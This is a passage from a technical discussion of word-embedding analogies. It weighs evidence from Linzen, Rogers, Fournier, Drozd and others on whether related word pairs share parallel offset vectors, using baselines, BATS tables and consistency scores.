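Researchers disagree somewhat about why the starting word wins. One explanation is that the offsets are so short that adding one hardly moves the starting word. Rogers and colleagues write that the offset typically has a very small effect on the starting word, and suggest that for plurals, subtracting two such similar vectors would leave a "nearly-null vector". Schluter goes further, inferring that the two words of a pair are often so close that they cancel each other out, because she found that 99% of the wrongly returned input words were the starting word.

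Fournier and colleagues disagree. They calculated what the terms of the score would be if the expected answer lay exactly at b + a* − a. In that case the offset term was about as large as the within-pair term, which means the offsets are roughly as long as the word vectors. The offset term is much smaller in the real data, which they attribute to the offsets pointing in different directions. They also argue that offsets have similar lengths, so if o_b is long enough to get from b to b*, o_a should be too.

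The evidence favours Fournier and colleagues. The inference from Schluter's 99% doesn't hold, because poorly aligned offsets of any length would fail the condition for beating the starting word. Shrinking both offsets to a tenth of their length would leave the required cosine between them at 0.5. High similarity between two words doesn't make their offset negligible either. At a cosine of 0.9, the offset is still 0.45 times as long as the word vectors, and it falls to a tenth of their length only at a cosine of 0.995.

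Thormeyer's result for the king example is direct evidence that woman − man is not close to zero. If it were, the target would have a cosine of nearly 1 with "king", but the cosine is 0.80, an angle of 37 degrees. The addition moves "king" a considerable distance, but not towards any particular word. Fournier and colleagues conclude that the target generally ends up far from every word in the vocabulary, and the starting word is merely the closest.

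An experiment by Rogers and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took ten verb pairs differing by the prefix "re-", such as "tell" and "retell", and added each pair's offset to "marry", excluding the input words from the possible answers. The ten offsets produced six different answers, including "fiancée", "eloped" and "marrying", whereas nearly null offsets would have produced the nearest neighbour of "marry" every time. Only the offset from "apply" to "reapply" produced "remarry".

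Length still matters because the condition depends on the product of the two offsets, so a longer step can make up for a badly aimed one. In the king example, multiplying woman − man by 1.4 before adding it would bring "queen" level with "king", and doubling it would put "queen" ahead by 0.95 to 0.80. But a longer step also reduces the influence of the starting word, making the search more like PairDirection, which finds female words whether or not they are royal.

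## How often the answer is already a near neighbour of the starting word

Linzen ran the Google set through three simpler searches that leave out or reverse part of the formula, to see how often closeness to the starting word is enough to find the expected answer. The offset method's score is easier to interpret when compared with theirs.

### Three baselines

All three searches exclude a, a* and b as answers. The offset method ranks each word x by cos(x, b) + cos(x, a*) − cos(x, a), and each baseline changes that sum:

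- **Only-b** keeps just the first term and returns the nearest neighbour of the starting word. For "king" it gives the same answer whether the example pair is man : woman or apple : apples.
- **Ignore-a** keeps the first two terms and returns the word nearest to a* + b. For the king question, that is a word similar to both "king" and "woman". The search therefore uses the kind of word the answer should be, but not the difference between "man" and "woman".
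- **Add-opposite** swaps the signs of the last two terms and returns the word nearest to b − (a* − a), here king − woman + man. Since this moves away from where the answer should be, it can only succeed if the answer is much closer to b than any other word is.

Plurals are the extreme case. In the space with a five-word context window, only-b scored 0.70 on them. The Google set has 1,332 plural questions, made by pairing each of 37 nouns with the other 36. Only-b gives practically the same answer every time a given noun is the starting word, so a score of 0.70 means that about 26 of the 37 nouns have their own plural as nearest neighbour.

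Add-opposite still scored 0.45 on plurals. It returns the plural only if the plural's lead over every other word in similarity to the singular is larger than the advantage the offset would have given it. Rogers and colleagues found that the offset method improved on the nearest neighbour by only 10% for this relation. Linzen concludes that plural questions may test only whether plurals tend to lie close to their singulars, not whether the offset is consistent. The baselines did poorly, however, on superlatives such as bad : worst.

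Ignore-a beat only-b in 10 of the 14 relations, so knowing the kind of answer usually helps. The table shows the offset method's overall accuracy in the three spaces and its lead, in percentage points, over these two baselines.

| Context words on each side | Offset method | Lead over ignore-a | Lead over only-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 41 | 42 |
| 5 | 60% | 29 | 36 |
| 10 | 58% | 26 | 33 |

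Only-b therefore scores 11%, 24% and 25% without using the example pair. In the two larger-window spaces, that is about 40% of the offset method's score.

Linzen points out that the two-word space has the lowest accuracy but the largest leads, and he takes it as the best evidence for consistent offsets. That may be too generous to the two-word space, because a lead can't exceed the share of questions the baseline gets wrong. If the offset method answers every question that only-b gets right, it also answers 47% of the remaining questions in the two-word and five-word spaces and 44% in the ten-word space, which is nearly the same. The same calculation for ignore-a gives 47%, 42% and 38%, so his ranking holds against that baseline.

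Spaces can also reach similar accuracy for different reasons. The three spaces scored about the same on nationalities and common capitals, but ignore-a accounted for much more of that accuracy in the space with a ten-word window than in the one with a two-word window. A wide window probably places words from the same topic, such as a country and its capital, close together regardless of how they are related.

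### Reversing the question

Linzen's other check reverses each question. For example, debug : debugging :: scream : ? becomes debugging : debug :: screaming : ?, with "scream" as the expected answer. If all pairs in a relation had the same offset, adding it to b would give b* and subtracting it from b* would give b, so the two versions should be equally easy.

Real offsets differ from pair to pair, but this alone can't make one direction harder than the other. The original target misses b* by (a* − a) − (b* − b), and the reversed target misses b by the same vector with its sign changed, so both misses are equally long. Any difference in accuracy has to come from the surrounding words, some of which may lie closer to one target than the expected answer does.

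Accuracy fell in most relations when Linzen reversed them, by 0.11 on average. For common capitals it fell from 0.90 to 0.53. One likely reason is that few words are closer to "Athens" than "Greece" is, while "Greece" has many other countries around it. "Athens" can therefore rank lower among the neighbours of "Greece", even though the cosine similarity between the two words is the same in both directions.

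He also compared the change in the offset method's accuracy with the change in only-b's accuracy on the same relations. The correlation was 0.72, so only-b statistically accounts for about half of the variation. With only 14 relations, a few large falls can strongly influence that figure. The equal misses are better evidence that the neighbourhoods matter, since they don't depend on the number of relations tested.

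The steepest fall was for US cities and their states, from 0.69 to 0.17. Linzen suggests that this is because many cities belong to one state. Two cities in California can't both reach "California" by the same offset unless they have the same vector, so the offsets have to vary. But this variation adds the same amount of error in both directions, whereas reversal increases the number of plausible answers. Chicago is in only one state, but Illinois has many cities, and only one of them counts as correct. For California : Sacramento :: Illinois : ?, a person might well answer "Springfield", since Sacramento is a state capital, and that would be marked wrong if the expected answer were "Chicago".

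Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017), in *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain*, found relations with several correct answers in both the Google set and BATS. In the medical test they built, about 16,000 of the 61,250 questions have more than one correct answer. They propose accepting any correct answer and recording how high the correct answers rank, which works without excluding the input words. The fall for US cities is therefore partly due to faulty marking, but the fall for capitals is harder to explain that way because each country in that relation presumably has one capital.

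### Similarity, rank and density in BATS

The Google set covers few relations whose words lie far apart. Rogers and colleagues grouped the questions in BATS by how similar the two words in each pair are, then calculated the offset method's accuracy for each group. They used GloVe and the GoogleNews vectors and excluded the input words as possible answers.

| Similarity of b and b* | GloVe, share of questions | GloVe, accuracy | GoogleNews, share of questions | GoogleNews, accuracy |
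|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 11.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 11.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 14.0 | 12.1 | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 15.9 | 17.3 | 16.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 14.0 | 29.7 | 18.0 | 27.2 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 10.1 | 56.2 | 18.4 | 57.8 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 10.3 | 77.3 | 9.7 | 78.1 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 3.1 | 85.5 | 1.3 | 83.5 |
| 0.9–1 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 | 90.5 |

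In GloVe, pairs with a similarity of at least 0.6 account for less than a quarter of the questions but about 62% of the correct answers. In the GoogleNews vectors, they account for 30% of the questions and about 75% of the correct answers. Other methods show the same trend as 3CosAdd. With GloVe, the accuracy of 3CosMul rose from 1.4% in the lowest-similarity group to 81.3% in the highest, and the accuracy of the classifier-based LRCos rose in much the same way.

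A cosine of 0.35 can be high in one space and ordinary in another, so rank is easier to compare. Rogers and colleagues also recorded where the starting word came among the neighbours of the expected answer:

| Rank of b among the neighbours of b* | GloVe, share of questions | GloVe, accuracy | GoogleNews, share of questions | GoogleNews, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten | 36.5 | 53.3 | 38.0 | 58.3 |
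| 10–20 | 6.8 | 22.8 | 8.1 | 22.1 |
| 20–30 | 4.5 | 15.5 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Beyond 90 | 41.6 | 6.5 | 43.2 | 2.2 |

(The table omits ranks 30 to 90, which together contain at most about a tenth of the questions.) Rogers and colleagues write that the two words were within ten neighbours of each other in nearly 40% of the successful questions, but their appendix shows that this is the share of all questions. Among the successful ones, the share works out at about 74% for GloVe and 85% for the GoogleNews vectors, which supports their case more strongly than the figure they give.

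Third, they measured how crowded the space is around the expected answer, using the answer's similarity to its fifth-nearest neighbour. They expected crowding to lower accuracy, but accuracy was higher where the space was more crowded. In GloVe, accuracy was 11.3% when that similarity was between 0.4 and 0.5, 28.9% between 0.5 and 0.6, and 44.2% between 0.6 and 0.7.

The word2vec density figures seem to use a different scale, with each cosine c converted to (c + 1)/2. The appendix prints the GloVe densities twice, and the second version matches the first after that conversion. If the word2vec figures were converted the same way, accuracy was 23.5% for cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6 and 28.7% for those between 0.6 and 0.8, a weaker trend in the same direction.

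Rogers and colleagues call this result counter-intuitive, and it seems to conflict with the idea that sparse neighbourhoods make questions easy. But they didn't hold within-pair similarity constant, and a word with many close neighbours often has its partner among them. "Followed" is likely to have "follow", "follows" and "following" nearby. These words crowd its neighbourhood, but they also mean that a question starting from "follow" starts very near the answer. The density figures are therefore weak evidence about the effect of crowding itself.

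The same caution applies, less severely, to the similarity figures. They pool 40 relations, and those with close pairs are largely inflections, which may also have more regular offsets. Going from "happy" to "happiness" changes the part of speech, which Rogers and colleagues note probably requires a longer move through the space. Some of the rise from 1% to over 80% may therefore reflect the type of relation rather than closeness. Only-b avoids this problem because it directly measures how well closeness alone performs.

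Rogers and colleagues conclude that a word takes part in hundreds of relations, and no space can put all its partners next to it. A high score then mostly means that the space happens to favour the relations the test's creators picked. This fits the low accuracy they found for synonyms and word formation, but it leaves open how much the offset adds once the two words are close.

### Where "queen" ranks near "king"

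Linzen doesn't single out the male–female relation when he discusses the baselines, but Church published the relevant cosines for the king question. In the GoogleNews vectors, "queen" (0.65) is at best the second-nearest neighbour of "king", because "kings" (0.71) is closer.

*Failing Word Analogies*, a tutorial from the chatbot software maker Rasa, lists the neighbours of "king" in another set of vectors, made with fastText. FastText builds a word's vector partly from the letter sequences in the word. "Kings" is again first, with a similarity of 0.76, and "queen" is second, with 0.71. Capitalised "King" (0.66) and "prince" (0.65) follow.

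Only-b therefore gets the king question wrong in both sets of vectors. The next table shows how five candidates score in the GoogleNews vectors when the search adds the offset woman − man, omits it, or subtracts it. As before, the scores leave out the length of the target.

| Candidate | Offset added | Nearest to "king" (only-b) | Offset subtracted (add-opposite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| queen | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
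| monarch | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| princess | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| prince | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| kings | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The king question gives quite different results from a typical plural. Adding the offset moves "queen" from second to first among these five words, and subtracting it drops "queen" to fourth, so the offset is partly responsible for the answer.

"Queen" starts only 0.06 behind "kings", and the full offset changes the gap between them by 0.27, so less than a quarter of the offset would put "queen" in first place.

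The "king" and "queen" example is also one of the method's better cases. The target king − man + woman has a cosine of 0.71 with "queen". In the same vectors, Rogers and colleagues found that the cosine between the target and the expected answer was 0.7 or more in only about 6% of BATS questions, and below 0.5 in about two thirds. The standard search was correct on 86.3% of the questions with a cosine between 0.7 and 0.8.

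### What closeness can and cannot explain

Defenders of the offset method can fairly reply that it beat the baselines in all 14 relations in Linzen's experiments, even plurals. That would be very hard to explain if the example pair contributed nothing.

Closeness between b and b* is not suspicious in itself. If "king" and "queen" differ only in gender, a good space should place them near each other. Suppose every male–female offset in a space were identical and had a length of 0.5. Each pair would then have a similarity of 0.875, and only-b would answer many of the questions correctly. A high only-b score is therefore compatible with perfectly parallel offsets, but it isn't evidence for them, because pairs with offsets of the same length in random directions would be equally similar.

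A strong baseline also leaves little room for improvement. Only-b scores 0.70 on plurals, so the offset method could lead by at most 0.30, even if every singular-plural pair had the same offset. A small lead on an easy relation therefore can't show whether the offsets are good.

The claim that such pairs differ only in gender is doubtful. Newman-Griffis and colleagues illustrate this with brother : sister :: husband : wife, a question from the Google set. Each pair has a male word and its female counterpart, but a brother and sister are also siblings, and a husband and wife are married to each other. Comparing the two offsets assumes either that both pairs share all of these relations or that gender outweighs the rest. Words for siblings or spouses may also be close partly because texts mention them together, regardless of how the space represents gender.

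Closeness to the starting word isn't enough to identify which relation is meant. "King" is near "kings", "queen" and "prince", which differ from it in number, gender and rank. BATS contains separate relations leading from "follow" to "follows", "following" and "followed". Only-b can give the right answer for at most one of them, and a search has to use the example pair to answer all three.

Ignore-a also takes account of the example pair without using the offset, since "walked" indicates that the answer should be in the past tense. The lead over ignore-a, 26 to 41 points overall, is more informative because it measures how much subtracting a helps. But it doesn't measure how parallel the offsets are. Subtracting "man" lowers the score of every word that resembles "man", including "kings", and that can be enough to bring "queen" to the top even when the two offsets are far from parallel.

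## Whether related word pairs share one direction

Measuring the angles between the offsets directly takes the rest of the vocabulary out of the test.

### Ten verb pairs and one answer

The table gives the full results of the experiment in which Rogers and colleagues added the offsets of ten "re-" verb pairs to "marry". For each pair, it shows the target's cosine similarity to the word the search returned and to "remarry".

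| Example pair | Word returned | Its similarity to the target | Similarity of "remarry" to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| acquire : reacquire | fiancée | 0.54 | below 0.51 |
| tell : retell | betrothed | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| engage : reengage | eloped | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| appear : reappear | marries | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| establish : reestablish | marries | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| invest : reinvest | marries | 0.59 | 0.57 |
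| adjust : readjust | marrying | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| arrange : rearrange | marrying | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| discover : rediscover | marrying | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| apply : reapply | remarry | 0.53 | 0.53 |

If the offsets were identical, every row would be the same. Rogers and colleagues conclude that the relation is irregular even for a prefix with a fairly constant meaning. They suggest that verbs for repeated actions should occur more often near words like "again", but that the increase need not be equal for every verb. They also mention the band Queen, which gives "queen" contexts unrelated to the difference between "man" and "woman".

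One success in ten makes the offsets look more different than they are. In the eight failures with exact figures for both "remarry" and the word that beat it, "remarry" scored only 0.01 to 0.10 lower. The pair with "apply" was the only one that worked, because the competing words happened to score lower. "Remarry" was closer to the target with "appear", "invest" and "adjust" than with "apply".

The table doesn't show that the offsets have anything in common, either. "Remarry" might score around 0.5 even with the offset of an unrelated pair, because it starts out near "marry". Fournier and colleagues similarly object that this is a single example with no baseline from unrelated pairs.

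### Two scores for a whole relation

To measure a whole relation, Fournier and colleagues first scale every offset to length one, so that only its direction counts:

o_i = (a_i* − a_i) / (length of a_i* − a_i)

Their first score, offset concentration, is the mean cosine between the offsets of different pairs. For N pairs it is

offset concentration = (sum of o_i · o_j over all i and j with i ≠ j) / (N × (N − 1))

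The average cosine between offsets equals 1 if all the offsets point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles on average. A BATS relation with 50 word pairs has 1,225 cosines to average.

A positive score doesn't prove that the vectors encode the relation. Suppose the countries lie in one region of the space and the capitals in another. This could happen if training only grouped similar words, a possibility Fournier and colleagues take from Schluter. The offset from France to Beijing would then point roughly the same way as the offset from China to Paris, since both go from the country region to the capital region. The vectors would distinguish capitals from countries without encoding which capital belongs to which country.

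The second score, pairing consistency, tests whether the correct matching makes a difference:

1. Compute the cosines between the offsets of all the true pairs.
2. Keep the first word of each pair in place and shuffle the second words, so that no word keeps its true partner.
3. Compute the cosines between the offsets of these shuffled pairs.
4. Find the probability that a cosine drawn at random from the first set is higher than one drawn from the second. Statisticians call this the area under the curve, or AUC.
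5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 50 shuffles and average the results.

pairing consistency = (sum of AUC(true cosines, shuffled cosines) over the 50 shuffles) / 50

A score of 0.5 means the true offsets are no more parallel than the shuffled ones, and 1 means every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one. The score uses only the order of the cosines, so if all the true cosines were 0.11 and all the shuffled ones 0.10, pairing consistency would be 1 even though the offsets would be close to perpendicular.

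### What the scores show for the GoogleNews vectors

Fournier and colleagues computed both scores for the 40 BATS relations. They also built artificial relations as controls by shuffling the pairings within a relation, combining the first words of one relation with the second words of another, or replacing one or both sides of the pairs with random words. The table gives averages for each type of relation.

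| Measure and set of pairs | Inflection | Word formation | World knowledge | Dictionary relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing consistency, true pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| Offset concentration, true pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Concentration, shuffled within a relation | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Concentration, two relations of the same type | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
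| Concentration, two relations of different types | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.223 | 0.134 |
| Concentration, random first words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| Concentration, random second words | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.137 | 0.059 |

When both words were random, offset concentration was zero, so the vectors have no general tendency to produce parallel offsets. But offsets can be concentrated even when only the words on one side form a group. Offsets from random words to the second words of world-knowledge relations had a concentration of 0.204, slightly higher than the 0.198 for the true pairs. Inflection was the only relation type for which the true pairs scored highest. Fournier and colleagues suggest that mismatched groups score high because they lie further apart, which makes the angles between the offsets smaller.

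Pairing consistency was about 0.5 for every control, as expected. For the true pairs, it was clearly above chance for inflection and word formation, but only slightly above for the other two types. World-knowledge offsets are more parallel than word-formation offsets (0.198 against 0.156), but this depends much less on matching the words correctly. Fournier and colleagues think some vectors score high on world-knowledge analogies because words of the same kind are grouped together.

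The offsets are far from parallel, as the early critics said, but they may still have something in common. A randomly chosen cosine between two true inflection offsets is higher than one between two shuffled offsets 85% of the time.

### How much of an offset the pairs share

A simple model gives a concentration of 0.295 a more concrete meaning. Suppose each offset is the sum of a common part c, the same for every pair, and a remainder peculiar to that pair. If the remainders are at right angles to c and to each other, and all the offsets have the same length L, the cosine between any two of them is

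cos(o_i, o_j) = (length of c)² / L²

This is the common part's share of the offset's squared length, because the squared lengths of perpendicular parts add up. For inflection, the average share would be about 30%, with the other 70% specific to the pair. Two such offsets are about 73 degrees apart, and each is about 57 degrees from the common direction. The 30% share is also well below the 50% required, when offsets are equally long, for the expected answer to outscore the starting word.

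The model assumes that the pairs share only one direction, but other arrangements can produce the same average. Suppose that a relation's 50 pairs form two groups of 25, with a cosine of 0.6 between offsets in the same group and 0 between offsets in different groups. The concentration would be 0.29, almost exactly the average for inflection, but the relation would have two directions.

Shuffled pairs also contain the common shift from one group of words to the other, so subtracting their score from the true pairs' score, which leaves 0.184 for inflection, does not give the real share of the relation. The offset from "student" to "apples" contains the shift from singular to plural, just as the offset from "student" to "students" does. It also contains everything that distinguishes students from apples, which largely cancels out when the words are correctly matched.

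Suppose the common shift has a squared length of 3. If correctly matched pairs have remainders with a squared length of 7, the shift's share is 3/10, or 0.30. If shuffled pairs have remainders with a squared length of 24, its share is 3/27, or 0.11. These shares are close to the actual scores for inflection, but they differ only because the shuffled pairs have larger remainders; the shift is the same. A gender direction would be the shift from words for men to words for women, so subtracting the shuffled score would remove part of what the calculation is meant to find.

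The same example would give a high pairing consistency, because the true offsets contain less that is specific to each pair. Closeness between partners can therefore raise this score too. Fournier and colleagues found that relations with more similar partners had higher pairing consistency, and they explain that closeness makes the common direction a larger part of the offset. In this model, closeness raises the score only when there is a common shift, since without one both sets of cosines would average zero. Pairing consistency is therefore a better test than the analogy search, which can succeed even when the offsets share no direction.

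### Other vectors and the male–female relation

Fournier and colleagues also computed pairing consistency for their other five sets of vectors. Two of these sets are the fixed vectors that the language models BERT and GPT-2 assign to words before taking account of the rest of the sentence.

| Vectors | Inflection | Word formation | World knowledge | Dictionary relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (GoogleNews) | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
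| GloVe | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.623 | 0.550 |
| dict2vec | 0.700 | 0.630 | 0.628 | 0.534 |
| Numberbatch | 0.924 | 0.805 | 0.674 | 0.552 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.517 |
| GPT-2 | 0.651 | 0.732 | 0.513 | 0.508 |

Numberbatch has the highest pairing consistency for all four types, although the standard analogy test ranks it near the bottom. On word formation, it answered 6.0% of the standard questions correctly, while GPT-2's vectors answered 35.9% despite their lower pairing consistency. Someone choosing vectors by analogy accuracy would therefore have rejected the most consistent set. This consistency can't be credited to training on text alone, because Numberbatch also uses a knowledge graph, which may contain some of the tested relations.

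For inflection, Numberbatch, GloVe and word2vec rank first, second and third on both accuracy in the unconstrained search and pairing consistency. For word formation, GPT-2 and BERT have the highest unconstrained accuracy, but Numberbatch has the highest pairing consistency. Letting the search return the input words is therefore no substitute for measuring the offsets.

None of these scores is for the male–female relation alone, because Fournier and colleagues report only the average for each type of relation, and male–female is one of ten world-knowledge relations. The study's code, bootphon's *Measuring regularities in word embeddings*, computes both scores for any set of vectors, but its documentation includes no results. The average of 0.559 for the GoogleNews vectors is weak evidence about male–female pairs. If the other nine relations scored 0.5, even a perfect male–female score would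 bring the average only to 0.55.

In the earlier king example, which uses illustrative values, the offsets from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" have a cosine of about 0.44, more than twice the average for world knowledge. Swapping the second words gives the offsets from "man" to "queen" and from "king" to "woman", which have a cosine of about −0.5. The correct matching therefore makes a large difference for these four words.

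But shuffling looks more damaging with two pairs than it usually is, because one swapped offset must go from commoner to royalty and the other from royalty to commoner. The two offsets therefore point partly in opposite directions. A shuffle of 50 pairs contains few such direct swaps. The comparison also covers only the most famous example, so it isn't evidence about "actor" and "actress" or any other pair in the relation.

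### Why plots of parallel pairs mislead

Many readers know the idea of a shared direction from plots in which the lines connecting countries to their capitals, or male words to female ones, run nearly parallel. To draw such a plot, a researcher has to reduce the word vectors from hundreds of dimensions to two, usually with principal component analysis, which finds the two perpendicular directions along which the plotted points vary most. Schluter argues that these plots are poor evidence for word analogies.

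If the researcher applies the method to the whole vocabulary, the plot's two directions may have nothing to do with the relation. The offsets could be parallel to each other but almost perpendicular to the plane of the plot, so they would barely be visible in it.

If a researcher applies principal component analysis only to the paired words, the plot is likely to look convincing whether or not the offsets between pairs are consistent. When countries form one cluster and capitals another, the distance between the clusters is often the largest source of variation, so one axis of the plot runs from one cluster to the other. Every line from a country to a capital then crosses the same gap. The calculation uses only the positions of the words, not which country goes with which capital. A reader could connect each country to the wrong capital and still get lines running in roughly the same direction.

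Flattening the offsets into a two-dimensional plot also hides most of what they don't share. Suppose the shared part is a fifth of each offset's squared length, about the average for world-knowledge pairs, and the plot's second axis captures another twentieth. The plot leaves out the remaining three quarters. Two offsets that are 78 degrees apart in the full space would then appear as lines that each typically lean only about 27 degrees from the shared direction.

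Schluter slightly overstates her criticism when she says that a plot will give the desired evidence whenever the words cluster at all. Clusters can be too close together for the gap between them to dominate the plot. A plot can also contain some information about the matching, because if the lines rarely cross, each capital lies roughly level with its own country. But the words' positions on the second axis can be compared without drawing lines, and agreement there shows only that partners resemble each other in one respect out of hundreds.

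### What averaging does to a direction

Researchers often average the offsets of many pairs to find the direction of a relation, then check how well each pair fits it. This flatters the direction, because every offset is part of the average it is compared with. Fournier and colleagues show that the mean cosine between the offsets and their own average is

mean cosine = square root of (1/N + (N − 1)/N × offset concentration)

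If 50 offsets are all at right angles to each other, the concentration is 0 and the mean cosine is the square root of 1/50, or 0.14. Each offset then appears to point slightly along the shared direction, even though the offsets have nothing in common. The table uses the formula to show how this effect depends on the number of pairs. The last column instead compares each offset with the average of the others, assuming that the cosine between any two offsets is the same.

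| Number of pairs | Concentration 0, own pair included | Concentration 0.2, own pair included | Concentration 0.2, own pair left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

Leaving the pair under test out of the average removes the problem. Perpendicular offsets then give a cosine of 0, however many pairs there are. Including the tested pair inflates the cosine most when there are few pairs. In the king example, the two offsets are 64 degrees apart, but each has a cosine of 0.85 with their average. Someone who saw only the 0.85 would think the pairs agreed closely.

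Averaging also helps because it keeps the common part while the remainders partly cancel. In the model used above, the average of 50 offsets with a concentration of 0.295 would have a cosine of about 0.98 with the common part, compared with only 0.54 for each individual offset. A researcher can therefore estimate a direction quite precisely even when the individual pairs follow it only loosely.

In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) tested whether using the average offset of many example pairs, instead of the offset of one, improves accuracy on analogy questions. With this method, called 3CosAvg, mean accuracy across the Google set's 14 relations rose from 66.6% to 78.3% for skip-gram and from 67.8% to 74.2% for GloVe. When averaged over questions instead of relations, however, GloVe's accuracy fell slightly, from 79.6% to 79.1%.

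This gain says nothing about whether the example words are correctly matched. When the offsets keep their original lengths, as in 3CosAvg, their average is just

(mean of all a*) − (mean of all a)

The average gender offset is the mean of the female words minus the mean of the male words, so it doesn't depend on how the words are paired. Matching "king" with "aunt" and "uncle" with "queen" would give exactly the same average. The average describes how female words as a group differ from male words as a group, which can be useful even if the individual offsets vary widely.

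### Finding the answer by class

LRCos, the classifier-based method that lost almost nothing when the search could return the input words, also comes from Drozd and colleagues. To answer the king question, the program goes through these steps:

1. Take the second words of the example pairs, such as "woman", "sister" and "actress", as examples of the right class.
2. Take the first words of the pairs, such as "man", "brother" and "actor", together with random words from the vocabulary, as examples of the wrong class.
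3. Train a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each word a probability of belonging to the right class.
4. Multiply each word's probability by its cosine similarity to "king", and return the word with the highest product.

LRCos can do without the exclusion rule. "King" has the highest possible similarity to itself, but it resembles the first words of the other pairs, so its probability of belonging with the second words should be low.

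Drozd and colleagues compared the methods on BATS with vectors they trained on about 5 billion words from Wikipedia and other web pages. They held out two pairs at a time and used the remaining ones as examples for 3CosAvg and LRCos. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Relation type | Skip-gram, offset method | Skip-gram, 3CosAvg | Skip-gram, LRCos | GloVe, offset method | GloVe, 3CosAvg | GloVe, LRCos |
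|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 61.0 | 69.8 | 87.2 | 59.9 | 68.8 | 74.6 |
| Word formation | 11.2 | 15.2 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 17.0 |
| World knowledge | 26.5 | 34.6 | 43.6 | 31.5 | 44.8 | 40.6 |
| Dictionary relations | 9.1 | 9.6 | 15.4 | 10.9 | 13.0 | 16.8 |

LRCos beats the offset method in every row, but it learns from up to 48 example pairs while the offset method uses one. 3CosAvg is a fairer comparison because it uses the same examples as LRCos. LRCos does much better than 3CosAvg on word formation with skip-gram, and worse on world knowledge with GloVe. Drozd and colleagues also say that LRCos significantly outperforms the offset method on the Google set. With GloVe, LRCos leads 70.9% to 67.8% when results are averaged over relations, but trails 73.7% to 79.6% when they are averaged over questions.

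LRCos uses logistic regression to score each word by its position along one direction. This direction only has to separate female words from male words and random words, so the offsets between paired words needn't be parallel to it or to each other. Like 3CosAvg, the classifier doesn't use information about how the example words are paired, so re-pairing them wouldn't change it. LRCos picks "queen" from among the female words by closeness to "king". Its success therefore supports the weakest of the three claims in the king equation, that male and female words occupy different regions, but leaves open whether the offsets are parallel.

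Drozd and colleagues also tried training a classifier on the offsets themselves, but report in a footnote that this was unsuccessful. In another experiment, they tested a filtered version of LRCos that gives less weight to the vector entries that best distinguish first words from second words. If "phone" and "phones" differed only in grammatical number, ignoring the entries for number should make their vectors nearly identical. On average the filter didn't help. With skip-gram, accuracy on BATS was 47.2% with the filter and 47.7% without it. This suggests that paired words differ in more than the relation, though reweighting individual entries is a crude way to remove a direction that may be spread across all of them.

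LRCos's remaining errors show the limits of relying on class and closeness. Drozd and colleagues hand-sorted the answers that both methods gave for the "re-" verbs with count-based vectors. The offset method was right 26% of the time and LRCos 48%. For 23% of the questions, the offset method returned another form of an input word, such as "growing" for "regrow", an error LRCos never made. But 28% of LRCos's answers were partly correct, against 14% for the offset method. These typically have the right form but the wrong meaning, as when ask : asks :: happen : ? gives "realizes". LRCos also does poorly on synonyms, which don't form a class of their own.

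Drozd and colleagues acknowledge that a method that learns from many examples may be too good at ignoring noise to serve as a benchmark. If an analyst has to train a classifier to find gender in the vectors, its success shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the information has the simple form the king equation suggests.

A relation could follow one exact rule without its word pairs sharing a direction. *Rotate King to get Queen* (2019) reports that orthogonal transformations, which rotate or reflect the space without changing lengths or angles, can represent word relations as well as adding an offset does. In two dimensions, for example, a quarter turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The same rule moves both points, but the offsets, (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), are at right angles.

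In that example, offset concentration would be 0 even though the relation is perfectly regular. A rotation is also much more flexible than an offset. In 300 dimensions, it has 44,850 independent parameters, compared with 300 for an offset, so it can easily fit a few dozen example pairs. Only its accuracy on pairs left out of the fitting would be evidence that the relation is a rotation.

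## Why training on word co-occurrence could produce parallel offsets

Offsets within a relation point partly the same way, although nobody designed skip-gram to produce that. Schluter argues that there is no reason to expect it. Training on contexts puts "Frenchman", "Spaniard" and "Dane" near each other, and likewise "French", "Spanish" and "Danish", but this doesn't make the offset from "Danish" to "Dane" match the offset from "French" to "Frenchman". Swapping the vectors of "Frenchman" and "Spaniard" would leave the average similarity within their group unchanged, but the old offset from "Spanish" would then lead to "Frenchman". Schluter concludes that correct analogies arise more or less by chance unless the training is designed to produce them.

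### Whether the swapped vectors would still fit the text

Skip-gram doesn't optimise average similarity, though. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, start from a result that Levy and Goldberg proved in another paper: skip-gram fits its training data best when, for every word w and context word c,

v(w) · u(c) = PMI(w, c) − log k

As before, v(w) is an input vector and u(c) an output vector, and k is the number of random pairs for each real one. PMI, or pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

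PMI(w, c) = log(p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)))

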